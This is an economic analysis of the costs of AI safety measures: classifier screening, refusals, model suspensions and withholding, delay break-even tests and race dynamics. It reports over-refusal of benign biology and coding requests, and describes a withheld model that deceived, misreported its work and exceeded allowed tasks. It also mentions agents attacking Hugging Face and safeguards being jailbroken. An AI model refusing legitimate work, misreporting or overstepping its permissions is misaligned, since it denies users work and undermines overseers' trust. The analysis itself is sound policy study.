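*C* is what the developer spends on serving the model, and *s* is the extra compute for screening, as a share of *C*. *F* is the revenue from legitimate requests that the developer refuses. *L* is the revenue from customers who leave, buy less or never get access. Only a share *m* of that revenue would have been profit. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. *W* is the cost of the staff who build the safeguards and vet users.

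When a developer withholds a model, *L* is all the revenue the model would have added, and the other terms are close to zero. The formula excludes the cost of training because the developer has spent that money either way.

A limit on volume costs a developer little while compute is scarce, as it was at Anthropic, because the developer can sell the same capacity to another customer. A developer with spare chips loses most of the sales above the limit.

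### How much compute screening uses

The best cost figures are for safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check a conversation for dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair that Anthropic built to block help with chemical weapons. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. The researchers trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. With the classifiers, the model refused more than 95% of attempts to get around its safeguards in automated tests, compared with 14% without them.

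This protection added 23.7% to the compute needed for inference. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, and adding 23.7% to that would be an extra $564 million. Anthropic already screens some of its traffic, so the $2.38 billion must include some of this cost. If it already included the full 23.7% increase, screening would account for $456 million of it.

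A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, reported a system that needs far less compute. Most of the saving comes from no longer running a compute-heavy check on every conversation. Suppose that one check by a small language model takes one unit of compute. In an intermediate design, a classifier about a third of that size read everything and passed about a tenth of the traffic to the small model, so the average was 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units. The final design replaces the smaller classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model has already computed while writing its answer. The probe takes almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of the traffic, which brings the average to 0.055 units, about an eighth of the earlier figure. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites several other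 studies that put a probe in front of a larger classifier, so the saving probably doesn't depend on anything specific to Anthropic.

Cunningham and colleagues report the overhead only relative to an older system. The dollar amounts in the last three rows below assume the older system added 23.7%, as the 2025 classifiers did.

| System | Extra serving compute | Cost on $2.38 billion | Traffic refused |
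|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 classifiers | 23.7% | $564 million | 0.38% |
| 2026, one classifier that reads the whole exchange | About 36% | $846 million | 0.038% |
| 2026, two classifiers in sequence | About 6.6% | $157 million | 0.036% |
| 2026, probe and classifier | About 0.8% | $20 million | 0.050% |

Only the 23.7% figure is a published share of inference compute. The older system in the 2026 comparison was a different version that refused 0.073% of traffic, and its overhead may have differed too. If it did, the $20 million estimate would change, but only a very large difference would make screening a major expense again.

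Screening free users would add as much as $152 million at the 2025 overhead and about $5 million at the 2026 overhead. Because Anthropic was short of compute, the chips used for screening could have served more customers. By the rough estimates given earlier, each extra dollar of serving compute brought in perhaps $1.27 to $2.50 of revenue in the third quarter. At those rates, $564 million of screening would displace $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion in sales, and $20 million would displace at most $50 million.

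### Legitimate requests refused

The 2025 classifiers raised refusals on Anthropic's chat service by 0.38 percentage points. The 2026 system flagged 0.05% of requests when Anthropic tried it on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both figures include requests that should have been refused, so they are upper limits on mistaken refusals and flags.

If every request brought in the same revenue, refusing 0.38% of them would have reduced Anthropic's revenue by $62 million and its profit by about $41 million in the first half of 2026. Refusing 0.05% would have reduced revenue by $8 million and profit by $5 million. The cheapest 2026 system refuses slightly more requests than the version with two classifiers, but it saves about $137 million in compute and loses only about $2 million more in revenue.

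These averages don't show how unevenly the refusals are spread across users. Suppose chemists and biologists send 1% of the requests and receive all of the refusals. An overall refusal rate of 0.05% then means the system blocks one in 20 of their requests. A laboratory that is blocked often enough may cancel its whole account, including its harmless work, and the loss then rises from *F* to the much larger *L*.

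*BioFirewall* (2026) shows how high the rate can be within one subject. The study had three Claude models judge whether biological sequences, some of them toxins and others benign, were hazardous.

| Model | Refused to assess toxins | Refused to assess benign sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 5 refused nearly six times as many benign sequences as Opus 4.8, but the difference in their refusal rates for toxins was within the margin of error. A developer may therefore be able to avoid many refusals of benign requests by telling safe and dangerous requests apart more accurately, without becoming more permissive. The task was a safety check, and a user who got a refusal still didn't know whether the sequence was dangerous.

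### Claude Fable and Mythos: one model, two sets of safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted finished models in 2026, and the US government did so once.

| Model and restriction | Who imposed it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5: screening of cybersecurity and biology requests | Anthropic | From release on 9 June, and tighter from 1 July |
| Claude Mythos 5: vetted partners only | Anthropic | From release on 9 June |
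| Fable 5 and Mythos 5: suspension | US Commerce Department, through export controls; Anthropic extended it to all users | 12 June to 1 July for Fable 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra: limits on cybersecurity functions | OpenAI | From release in September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra: release withheld | OpenAI | Open-ended, announced on 28 September |

Neither company's announcements put a dollar figure on the loss, so any estimate has to come from prices, dates and total revenue.

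Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*, Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to the roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing security flaws. Everyone else could buy Fable 5. Anthropic could therefore earn money from the training run in every field where it considered the model safe, and gave up only wider sales of the model's cybersecurity and biology functions. OpenAI took the same approach to limiting GPT-6 Astra.

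Anthropic can still earn revenue from a request that Fable 5 blocks. In most cases the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, as Fortune (2026) reported at the launch. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 4.8. If Anthropic charges the lower price for a diverted request, it loses half the revenue but saves some compute.

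The 0.05% refusal rate is a poor guide to Fable 5, because Cunningham and colleagues measured it on an earlier model, with a filter designed only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set its cybersecurity filters to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, with a much larger "safety margin" than at any earlier launch. Anthropic expected this to frustrate users, but accepted that so it could offer the rest of the model widely. The announcement doesn't give the share of requests blocked.

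Staff may now cost more than the screening compute. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. It has since promised round-the-clock monitoring of reports of new ways to get past the safeguards. It hasn't said how many people this takes, but 200 people at $1 million a year each would cost $100 million in half a year, five times the estimate for the cheapest screening system. Anthropic also gives up whatever the transferred staff would have built in their old teams.

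### The 18-day suspension of Fable 5

Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order followed a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, that its researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own platforms, but customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

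The 18 full days without Fable 5 all fell in the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue averaged $127 million a day. Revenue was growing fast, so it was probably above that average by late June. At the third quarter's average of $184 million a day, revenue from all products over those 18 days would have been $3.3 billion.

The loss must have been far smaller, because the company's other models stayed available, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Government Order* noted. Suppose Fable 5 would have brought in a fifth of the $3.3 billion, or $660 million, and customers did the same work with Opus 4.8 at half the price. Anthropic would then have lost $330 million in revenue, about 3% of the quarter's total. The one-fifth share is invented and may be too high for a model that had been on sale for three days. Anthropic had also planned to include Fable 5 in its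 main subscriptions at no extra charge until 22 June, so those subscribers would have paid nothing more for it during the first ten days of the suspension.

Anthropic's second-quarter results show no obvious loss from the suspension of Fable 5. Before the suspension, the company had projected revenue of about $10.9 billion and operating income of about $559 million, according to Asianet Newsable. It reported $11.56 billion and $974 million, according to Financial Express. It might have earned more without the suspension.

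Investors had more reason to worry about another order than about the lost sales. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares the forecasting company's predictions from before and after the order. The median forecast for Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, but the chance of a share listing before 21 May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%. The 10th-percentile forecast for Anthropic's market value 90 days after listing fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion after the government lifted the order.

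This is one forecaster's judgement, and other news moved the forecasts at the same time. But FutureSearch plausibly argues that some of the damage would outlast the order, because investors now knew that the government could switch off Anthropic's best product at short notice. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that similar actions could cause "significant reputational harm", according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The listing went ahead in November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch's median forecast from June.

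Customers also faced costs. The law firm Steptoe advised clients not to rely on a single model for critical work, since it could become unavailable without warning. A business that follows this advice has to test and maintain a second supplier's model, and will probably move some of its spending to that supplier permanently. Fortune (2026) suggested that foreign customers might turn to models from their own countries, and that OpenAI might hesitate over its next release for fear of losing billions of dollars to a similar order.

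The safety benefit of the suspension is disputed. Anthropic tested weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and says they found the same software flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. If so, shutting off Fable 5 kept little from attackers. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and according to FutureSearch, the White House adviser David Sacks said the company had "refused to fix" a problem that was "easily resolved".

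As a remedy, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Coding is a large part of Anthropic's business, so over a year these extra refusals could cost more than the 18 days did.

### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, but decided against it after internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done in some tests, and went beyond the tasks it was allowed to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called the decision a trade-off.

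A classifier like the ones Anthropic uses would not have solved this. It can block questions about a dangerous subject, but these faults could appear in any long task. OpenAI had designed the model to do long tasks with less human help, so restricting them would have removed much of the reason to buy it.

OpenAI's loss is the extra profit that GPT-6.1 would have earned over GPT-6 until a better model replaced it. This may be small if the replacement comes soon. If OpenAI can correct the model's behaviour by training the same base model further, it avoids paying for pretraining again, and the decision delays the return on its investment instead of wiping it out. Releasing the model could also have cost OpenAI money, because businesses may stop using an AI agent that misreports its own work.

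### Whether throttling is cheaper than a compute cut

Screening has a much lower direct cost than cutting compute. Running the 2025 classifiers for half a year would have cost Anthropic $564 million, little more than the cost of leaving all its research compute idle for two weeks (about $460 million at first-half prices). The 2026 system would cost less over the same half-year than a single idle day. Throttling also keeps most of the revenue that pays for chips under take-or-pay contracts. A developer can loosen an overly strict filter within days, while research time lost to a compute cut is much harder to recover.

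Withholding a finished model can cost as much as a compute cut that delays the next model by the same length of time, since customers go without the better model in both cases. It may cost more, because the developer has already paid for a training run it would have skipped had it known it could never release the result.

The main objection to throttling is that the capability still exists. Someone who steals a copy of the model gets it without the filters around it. The developer can also keep using the model, including to build the next one, unless it limits its own use too, as Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait does. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which suggests a lower bar for models it keeps internal. Yet some of the most serious incidents of 2026 came from models under test, and filters on customers' requests would not have prevented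 them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and Rai reports that an experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health database.

Throttling takes more compute when it also covers internal use. OpenAI's monitoring of its most capable models uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, while Anthropic's least compute-intensive customer filter uses less than 1%. The two systems do different jobs, but the difference suggests that monitoring agents that work for hours with access to a company's own systems will take proportionally more compute than screening customers.

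Throttling can also speed up research, because a developer that doesn't release a model can use the chips that would have served it to customers for experiments instead. This hardly weakens the case for throttling if a government is worried about hackers or weapons, since throttling stops most misuse by customers at a small fraction of the cost of a compute cut. But if the government wants safety research to have more time before the next model arrives, throttling could shorten that time, even if it costs little.

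## What the public gives up when better models come later

A developer's lost revenue is a poor measure of what a delay costs everyone else. Suppose a small firm pays $200 a month for an AI coding assistant that saves it $1,000 of work. A better model would save it $1,500 and cost $300. Each month that model is delayed, the developer loses $100 of revenue, but the firm loses $400, which is the $500 of extra savings minus the extra $100 it would have paid. Economists would call the firm's $400 a loss of consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay.

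Revenue also leaves out harm to people who neither buy nor sell the model. If criminals used the better model to do $450 of damage a month for each customer it served, a delay would cost society only $50 a month per customer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Jones (2025), describes the actions of AI labs as having "huge externalities", meaning effects on outsiders that prices don't reflect. Stock-market losses leave out the same things, since share prices reflect expected profits.

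### What existing models can still provide

The benefits of AI could still grow during a halt to frontier training. Developers could fine-tune existing models (train them a little further for particular tasks), improve the software around them and run them more cheaply. Businesses could reorganise their work to make better use of them. The public would lose only the benefits that need a new frontier model. In September 2026 a forum user asked how large that loss would be, in economic growth or capability per year, and had not seen a good analysis.

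How much the public gives up depends on how long the halt lasts. In a hypothetical example, AI's benefits to the public are worth 100 in the year before the halt.

| Year of the halt | Benefits with new models | Benefits with existing models only | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 130 | 20 |
| 2 | 220 | 155 | 65 |
| 3 | 320 | 170 | 150 |

In the first year of a delay, wider adoption of existing models makes up for most of the missing progress. The loss then grows quickly, because the best uses of the old models run out while new models would have kept improving. If businesses have barely begun to use existing models, the public loses little from a delay of a few months.

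### What GATE can estimate

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, links compute to total economic output. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which developers divide between training and inference. The model uses the amount of each to calculate what share of work tasks AI can do and how much digital labour is available to do them. That labour combines with human workers and capital to produce output, part of which pays for more AI.

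A user could estimate how much a compute limit would reduce consumption by running the model with and without the limit. The loop between output and investment matters here because a limit that lowers output today also leaves less to invest tomorrow. An optional setting accounts for research benefits that investors don't capture. With that setting on, investors already spend too little on AI research, so a limit moves spending further from the level that would maximise consumption.

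*GATE* is better suited to studying long-term paths than short pauses. It assumes a planner who invests to maximise the long-run value of consumption, whereas the real economy has competing companies with fixed contracts. It reduces all algorithmic progress to a single number, so it can't separate what a frontier run adds from what better tools add to an old model. As noted earlier, its measure of effective compute is also too high after a sudden cut, so it would understate the losses from the cut. It measures gains and losses in consumption, so it can estimate the benefits a limit postpones but not the catastrophe a limit might prevent.

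### The break-even test

A delay is worth its cost if:

fall in the probability of catastrophe × value at stake > benefits postponed

Jones notes that average US consumption was $56,000 a person in 2023, and that US government agencies value a life at about $10 million. If better models would have raised consumption by 3% in that year, and the country catches up fully afterwards, a one-year delay costs each person $1,680. The delay breaks even if it lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone by 0.017 percentage points ($1,680 divided by $10 million), or about 1 in 6,000.

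| Assumption changed | Benefits postponed, per person | Break-even fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,680 | 0.017 points |
| A life is worth $5 million | $1,680 | 0.034 points |
| Better models would also have cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.9% | $11,680 | 0.12 points |
| They would have cut it to 0.5% | $51,680 | 0.52 points |
| The country never catches up, and loses 3% of consumption for 40 years | $67,200 | 0.67 points |

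The threshold depends mostly on whether people die because of the delay and whether its effects last. The 3% is an invented figure, and the last row ignores discounting. The test counts only people alive today. Including future generations, at twice the total value of people alive today, would lower every threshold by two-thirds. But the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on future generations, as Shulman and Thornley argue from standard cost-benefit analysis in *Longtermism's Limited Role*.

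The reduction in risk from a year's delay is far less certain than any of these inputs. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. In his scenario, a policy that delays development by at most a year leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. That reduction would be at least a hundred times what any row of the table requires, but the scenario takes its numbers from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, which advocates pacing. If the extra safety research achieved nothing, the delay would fail every row. Gan reports risk and the loss of customer services separately, without converting one into the other.

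### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, studies how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as:

growth rate > yearly risk × value of a year of life

For an average American, a year of life is worth about 6 times yearly consumption. At that value, the gain of 10% exceeds the expected loss of 6%. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them. They should stop when it is worth 10 times their yearly consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

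How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2. Let *c* be consumption relative to today:

γ = 1: value of a year = 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 when *c* = 55

γ = 2: value of a year = 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when *c* = 1.57

With γ = 1, people should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, so they should not use the AI at all.

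Jones's second model has a single risk at the moment of adoption. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10%, and death rates halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth barely raises the acceptable risk, because people who are already rich gain little from more consumption. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk a lot, because they directly offset the risk of death.

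These figures compare adopting AI with never adopting it. A temporary delay gives up much less, so it can be worthwhile even when the risk is far lower. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety research can still lower the risk. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. In the results from corrected code dated August 2025, some pause is best in certain cases.

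### How much safety is worth buying

Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive and estimates how much to spend on making it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per head ($85,000). In his baseline, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with varied inputs, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP a year, although in a third of them it is zero.

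The baseline result fails the break-even test. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person, while a 0.33-point fall in risk is worth about $33,000. The model appears to compare ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption, which makes safety look about ten times as valuable as it should. The simulations use the same model, so their average is probably too high as well.

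With consistent units, the baseline inputs would justify no spending, because Jones assumes that spending a whole year's GDP removes only a quarter of a percentage point of risk. Spending becomes worthwhile again if the initial risk is 5%, the lower of two median estimates from a survey of AI researchers that he cites. The case therefore depends on how large the risk is and how much the spending reduces it. A compute limit has to meet the same standard, and it should also reduce risk more than spending the same amount directly on safety research would.

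### Why slower progress can raise total risk

The break-even test assumes that a delay makes catastrophe less likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, show how it could do the opposite. If danger comes from living with a given level of technology, then:

total risk = sum over all levels of (yearly risk at that level × years spent there)

Suppose civilisation has to pass through a stage with a 0.5% yearly chance of catastrophe. If it gets through in 20 years, the total risk is about 10%. At half the speed it takes 40 years, and the risk is 18%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so growth also leads them to protect themselves well sooner. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and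 may be high.

This result is about speeding up or slowing down all technology together. A compute limit slows AI while vaccines, security and safety research carry on, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that slowing dangerous technologies selectively may work better. They also give a case in which acceleration is disastrous. Yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by a danger factor that shrinks on a fixed schedule, whatever the speed of technology:

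yearly risk = (1 + *t*)^*k* × (1 + *t*)^−2

Here *t* is time in years and *k* sets the speed of technological progress. The chance of long-run survival is about 26% if *k* is 0.25, 14% if it is 0.5, and zero if it is 1 or more. Supporters of pacing expect a similar effect, because they think safety research will continue while developers hold back capabilities.

Danger can also come from the step to a new technology rather than from living with it. If each step carries a fixed risk, delaying it doesn't change that risk. In Gan's analysis, which includes both kinds of danger, slowing down adds months of exposure to existing models and helps only if safety research makes the next step less dangerous.

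The argument that wealth brings safety also has a weakness. Growiec and Prettner (2025) note in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a lack of coordination could stop societies from acting on the risk. Similarly, a commenter in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected to an early draft because fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are.

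### How long it is worth waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by ending ageing. If it must be launched now or never, launching it raises their life expectancy unless the risk that it kills everyone exceeds about 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

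With the option to wait, the best delay in years is:

*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

*p* is the risk of launching today, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ (1/40) and *m*₁ (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero. It gives these results:

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
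|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays are justified when safety improves at a moderate rate or when the initial risk is very high. Waiting achieves little if safety improves very slowly, and a short wait is enough if it improves very fast.

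The best length of delay depends heavily on the death rate before launch. A rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day comes to only about 0.8% of the world's 8 billion people a year. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, lowering the death rate from 2.5% to 0.8% raises the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years. The true figure is somewhat shorter, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

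The delays are longer if future years of life are discounted by 3% a year, and shorter if quality of life is better after launch. Old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch. Bostrom leaves out future generations, who have the most to lose from a failed launch, but he notes that counting them could in theory justify even very long delays.

Bostrom also argues that the timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Once a dangerous system exists, researchers can test it directly and use it to help with safety work, so a month of waiting should improve safety more than it would have earlier. He therefore favours fast progress towards advanced AI, then a pause of months or a few years before full deployment. On that view, a compute cut today would delay the benefits of AI when waiting does the least good, and a government should instead prepare to hold back a finished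 system.

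## How rivals change the cost, and how a limit divides it among developers

The cost of a compute cut to one developer depends on whether its rivals make the same cut, because customers leave only if a rival has a better model.

### A cut made alone and a cut made together

Suppose two equal developers, A and B, each consider a compute cut that would delay their next model by three months. The delay costs a developer $600 million in profit. If only one cuts, it loses a further $900 million in profit to the other. Each cut also makes a catastrophe less likely, which is worth $400 million to each developer, whoever makes the cut. The table uses these invented figures, in millions of dollars.

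| | A's profit | B's profit | Value of lower risk, to each | A overall | B overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cuts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A cuts | −1,500 | +900 | +400 | −1,100 | +1,300 |
| Only B cuts | +900 | −1,500 | +400 | +1,300 | −1,100 |
| Both cut | −600 | −600 | +800 | +200 | +200 |

Cutting alone costs A $1.5 billion in profit, two and a half times what the same cut costs when B makes it too. Each developer is better off not cutting, whatever the other does, so neither cuts, although both would be $200 million better off if both did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a rule that binds both developers solves it.

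The dilemma exists only if each cut is worth between $300 million and $1.5 billion to each developer. Below that range, both would prefer to carry on, and above it, each would cut even if the other didn't. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the usual framing and lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom.

Anthropic's stated positions fit the table. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing dangerous models, and dropped its pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In June it said it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. It wrote that a pause by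 one company "would change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Felstead (2026), *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Zvi similarly concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

Anthropic would benefit from limits on its rivals, so these statements are weak evidence of how much a developer would lose by pausing alone. Its delay to pretraining suggests that it can withstand a short pause alone.

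### What race models add

The payoff table allows each developer one decision, but real developers can watch each other and respond. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Whether restraint can last without a government depends on the size of that risk:

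pacing can last if risk ≥ (1 − *g*) × (α − β)

racing can last if risk ≤ (1 − *g*) × α

*g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how fast that profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. At low risk the firms always race, and at high risk they do not race permanently. At intermediate risk, either pattern can sustain itself.

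One of their examples falls in between, with α = 2, β = 1, *g* = ½ and a risk of 0.9. By their formulas, two firms that start level are each worth 0.40 times their starting rate of profit if they pace together and 0.345 times if they race, so joint restraint raises each firm's value by 16%. A firm with a small lead that slows down until its rival catches up, and then races again, is worth 0.340 times its starting rate of profit, so this brief lone restraint lowers its value by about 1.5%.

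Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a rival can't see a new model until its release, a firm that breaks a pacing arrangement has longer to build a lead before the rival responds. In the middle range of risk, pacing lasts only if the gap between development and release is short enough. Rules that make developers disclose their internal models could therefore reduce what a developer loses by holding back.

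Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts a price on another month of delay. He considers three developers during the takeoff period, which runs from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms human experts in every field. A developer accepts another month only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard, the running total of monthly danger, by at least:

for a racing developer: *N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

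under a common rule: *r*

*N* is the number of developers and *r* is the monthly discount rate. κ is how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With Gan's inputs, a racing developer needs a reduction of about 0.083, while a common rule that maximises the developers' joint payoff needs only 0.0025. The racing developer needs 33 times as much because it bears only a third of the danger it adds and risks losing the market.

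| Gan's scenario | Share of compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One cuts to 0.06%, and the others respond | 35% at the other two | Differs by developer | 57% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A developer that restrains itself alone bears a higher cost than it would under a common rule at the same level, and achieves only about 27% of the risk reduction.

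Its rivals slow down somewhat in this example, but that isn't guaranteed. Gan finds that when there are *N* developers, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each developer keeps without winning. That is always true with two developers, but with three the prize must be worth more than three times that amount. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a more hopeful result from another model, in which one company's credible commitment to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too.

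Gan calls his numbers illustrative. He chose κ so that racing developers would spend half their compute on research, and the 75% risk again comes from the AI Futures Project. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a racing developer requires 6.9 times as much as a common rule would, instead of 33 times. He also leaves customer revenue out of the developers' payoffs, which greatly understates the cost of an almost complete halt to research.

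*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents the other model. In it, above a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects to lose from reaching AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. If the model is right, heavy spending on the race doesn't prove that a joint slowdown would make the developers worse off.

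### How long the US lead over China would last

A limit on every American developer is still one-sided if Chinese developers carry on. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by about four to eight months. It thinks China would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American development halted, because Chinese developers would have no new American models to distil and fewer American algorithms to use. It considers a year long enough to reduce risk substantially.

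The gap between those two estimates shows how much depends on American help. Measure the lead in months of progress at today's pace, and each country's speed relative to that pace:

months until the lead is gone = lead ÷ (China's speed − US speed)

The table starts from a six-month lead, the middle of the range.

| US development | China keeps today's speed | China slows to half speed |
|---|---|---|
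| Halts | 6 months | 12 months |
| Slows to a sixth | 7 months | 18 months |
| Slows to a half | 12 months | The lead never closes |

The AI Futures Project's estimate of a year matches the right-hand column. The project estimates about half as long if Chinese developers depend less on American work than it assumes. It advocates pacing and doesn't show how it reached either estimate. Even if the lead is a year, a year-long halt would use all of it and leave no margin for error.

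Theft could shorten the lead further. The project says American companies are far from secure against foreign governments, so China might obtain a new model soon after its developer does. It argues that this supports pacing, since companies that slowed down while improving their security might end up with a larger lead. But poor security also means the present lead may be smaller than it looks. If China comes close to overtaking American developers, the project would fall back on having them speed up again. That requires the government to notice in time, and developers may need weeks to move chips back into research.

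Gan's common rule achieves far less when it can delay takeoff by only 12 months. A domestic limit is therefore much more valuable if China joins it, which would require both countries to verify compliance.

### Dividing a cut among three developers

A government that limits the whole industry still has to decide how much each developer gives up. Suppose three developers use 100, 60 and 20 units of research compute, and the government wants to halve the total to 90. Each developer gives up its least valuable work first, so every further unit costs it more than the last:

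loss = ½ × *k* × (units given up)²

Let *k* be $1 million for the largest developer, $3 million for the middle one and $6 million for the smallest. The losses below are in billions of dollars.

| Rule | Units left | Largest | Middle | Smallest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal 50% cut | 50, 30, 10 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 0.30 | 2.90 |
| Uniform cap of 50 | 50, 50, 20 | 1.25 | 0.15 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Uniform cap of 35 | 35, 35, 20 | 2.11 | 0.94 | 0 | 3.05 |
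| Permits for half of past use, then trade | 40, 40, 10 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 2.70 |
| 30 permits each, then trade | 40, 40, 10 | 2.40 | 1.20 | −0.90 | 2.70 |

The middle developer loses most under the equal cut, even though the largest gives up more compute. Under a cap, the largest loses most and the smallest loses nothing. The cap of 50 seems to cost little because it removes only 60 units instead of 90. To leave 90 units, the cap has to be 35, which costs more than any other rule in the table.

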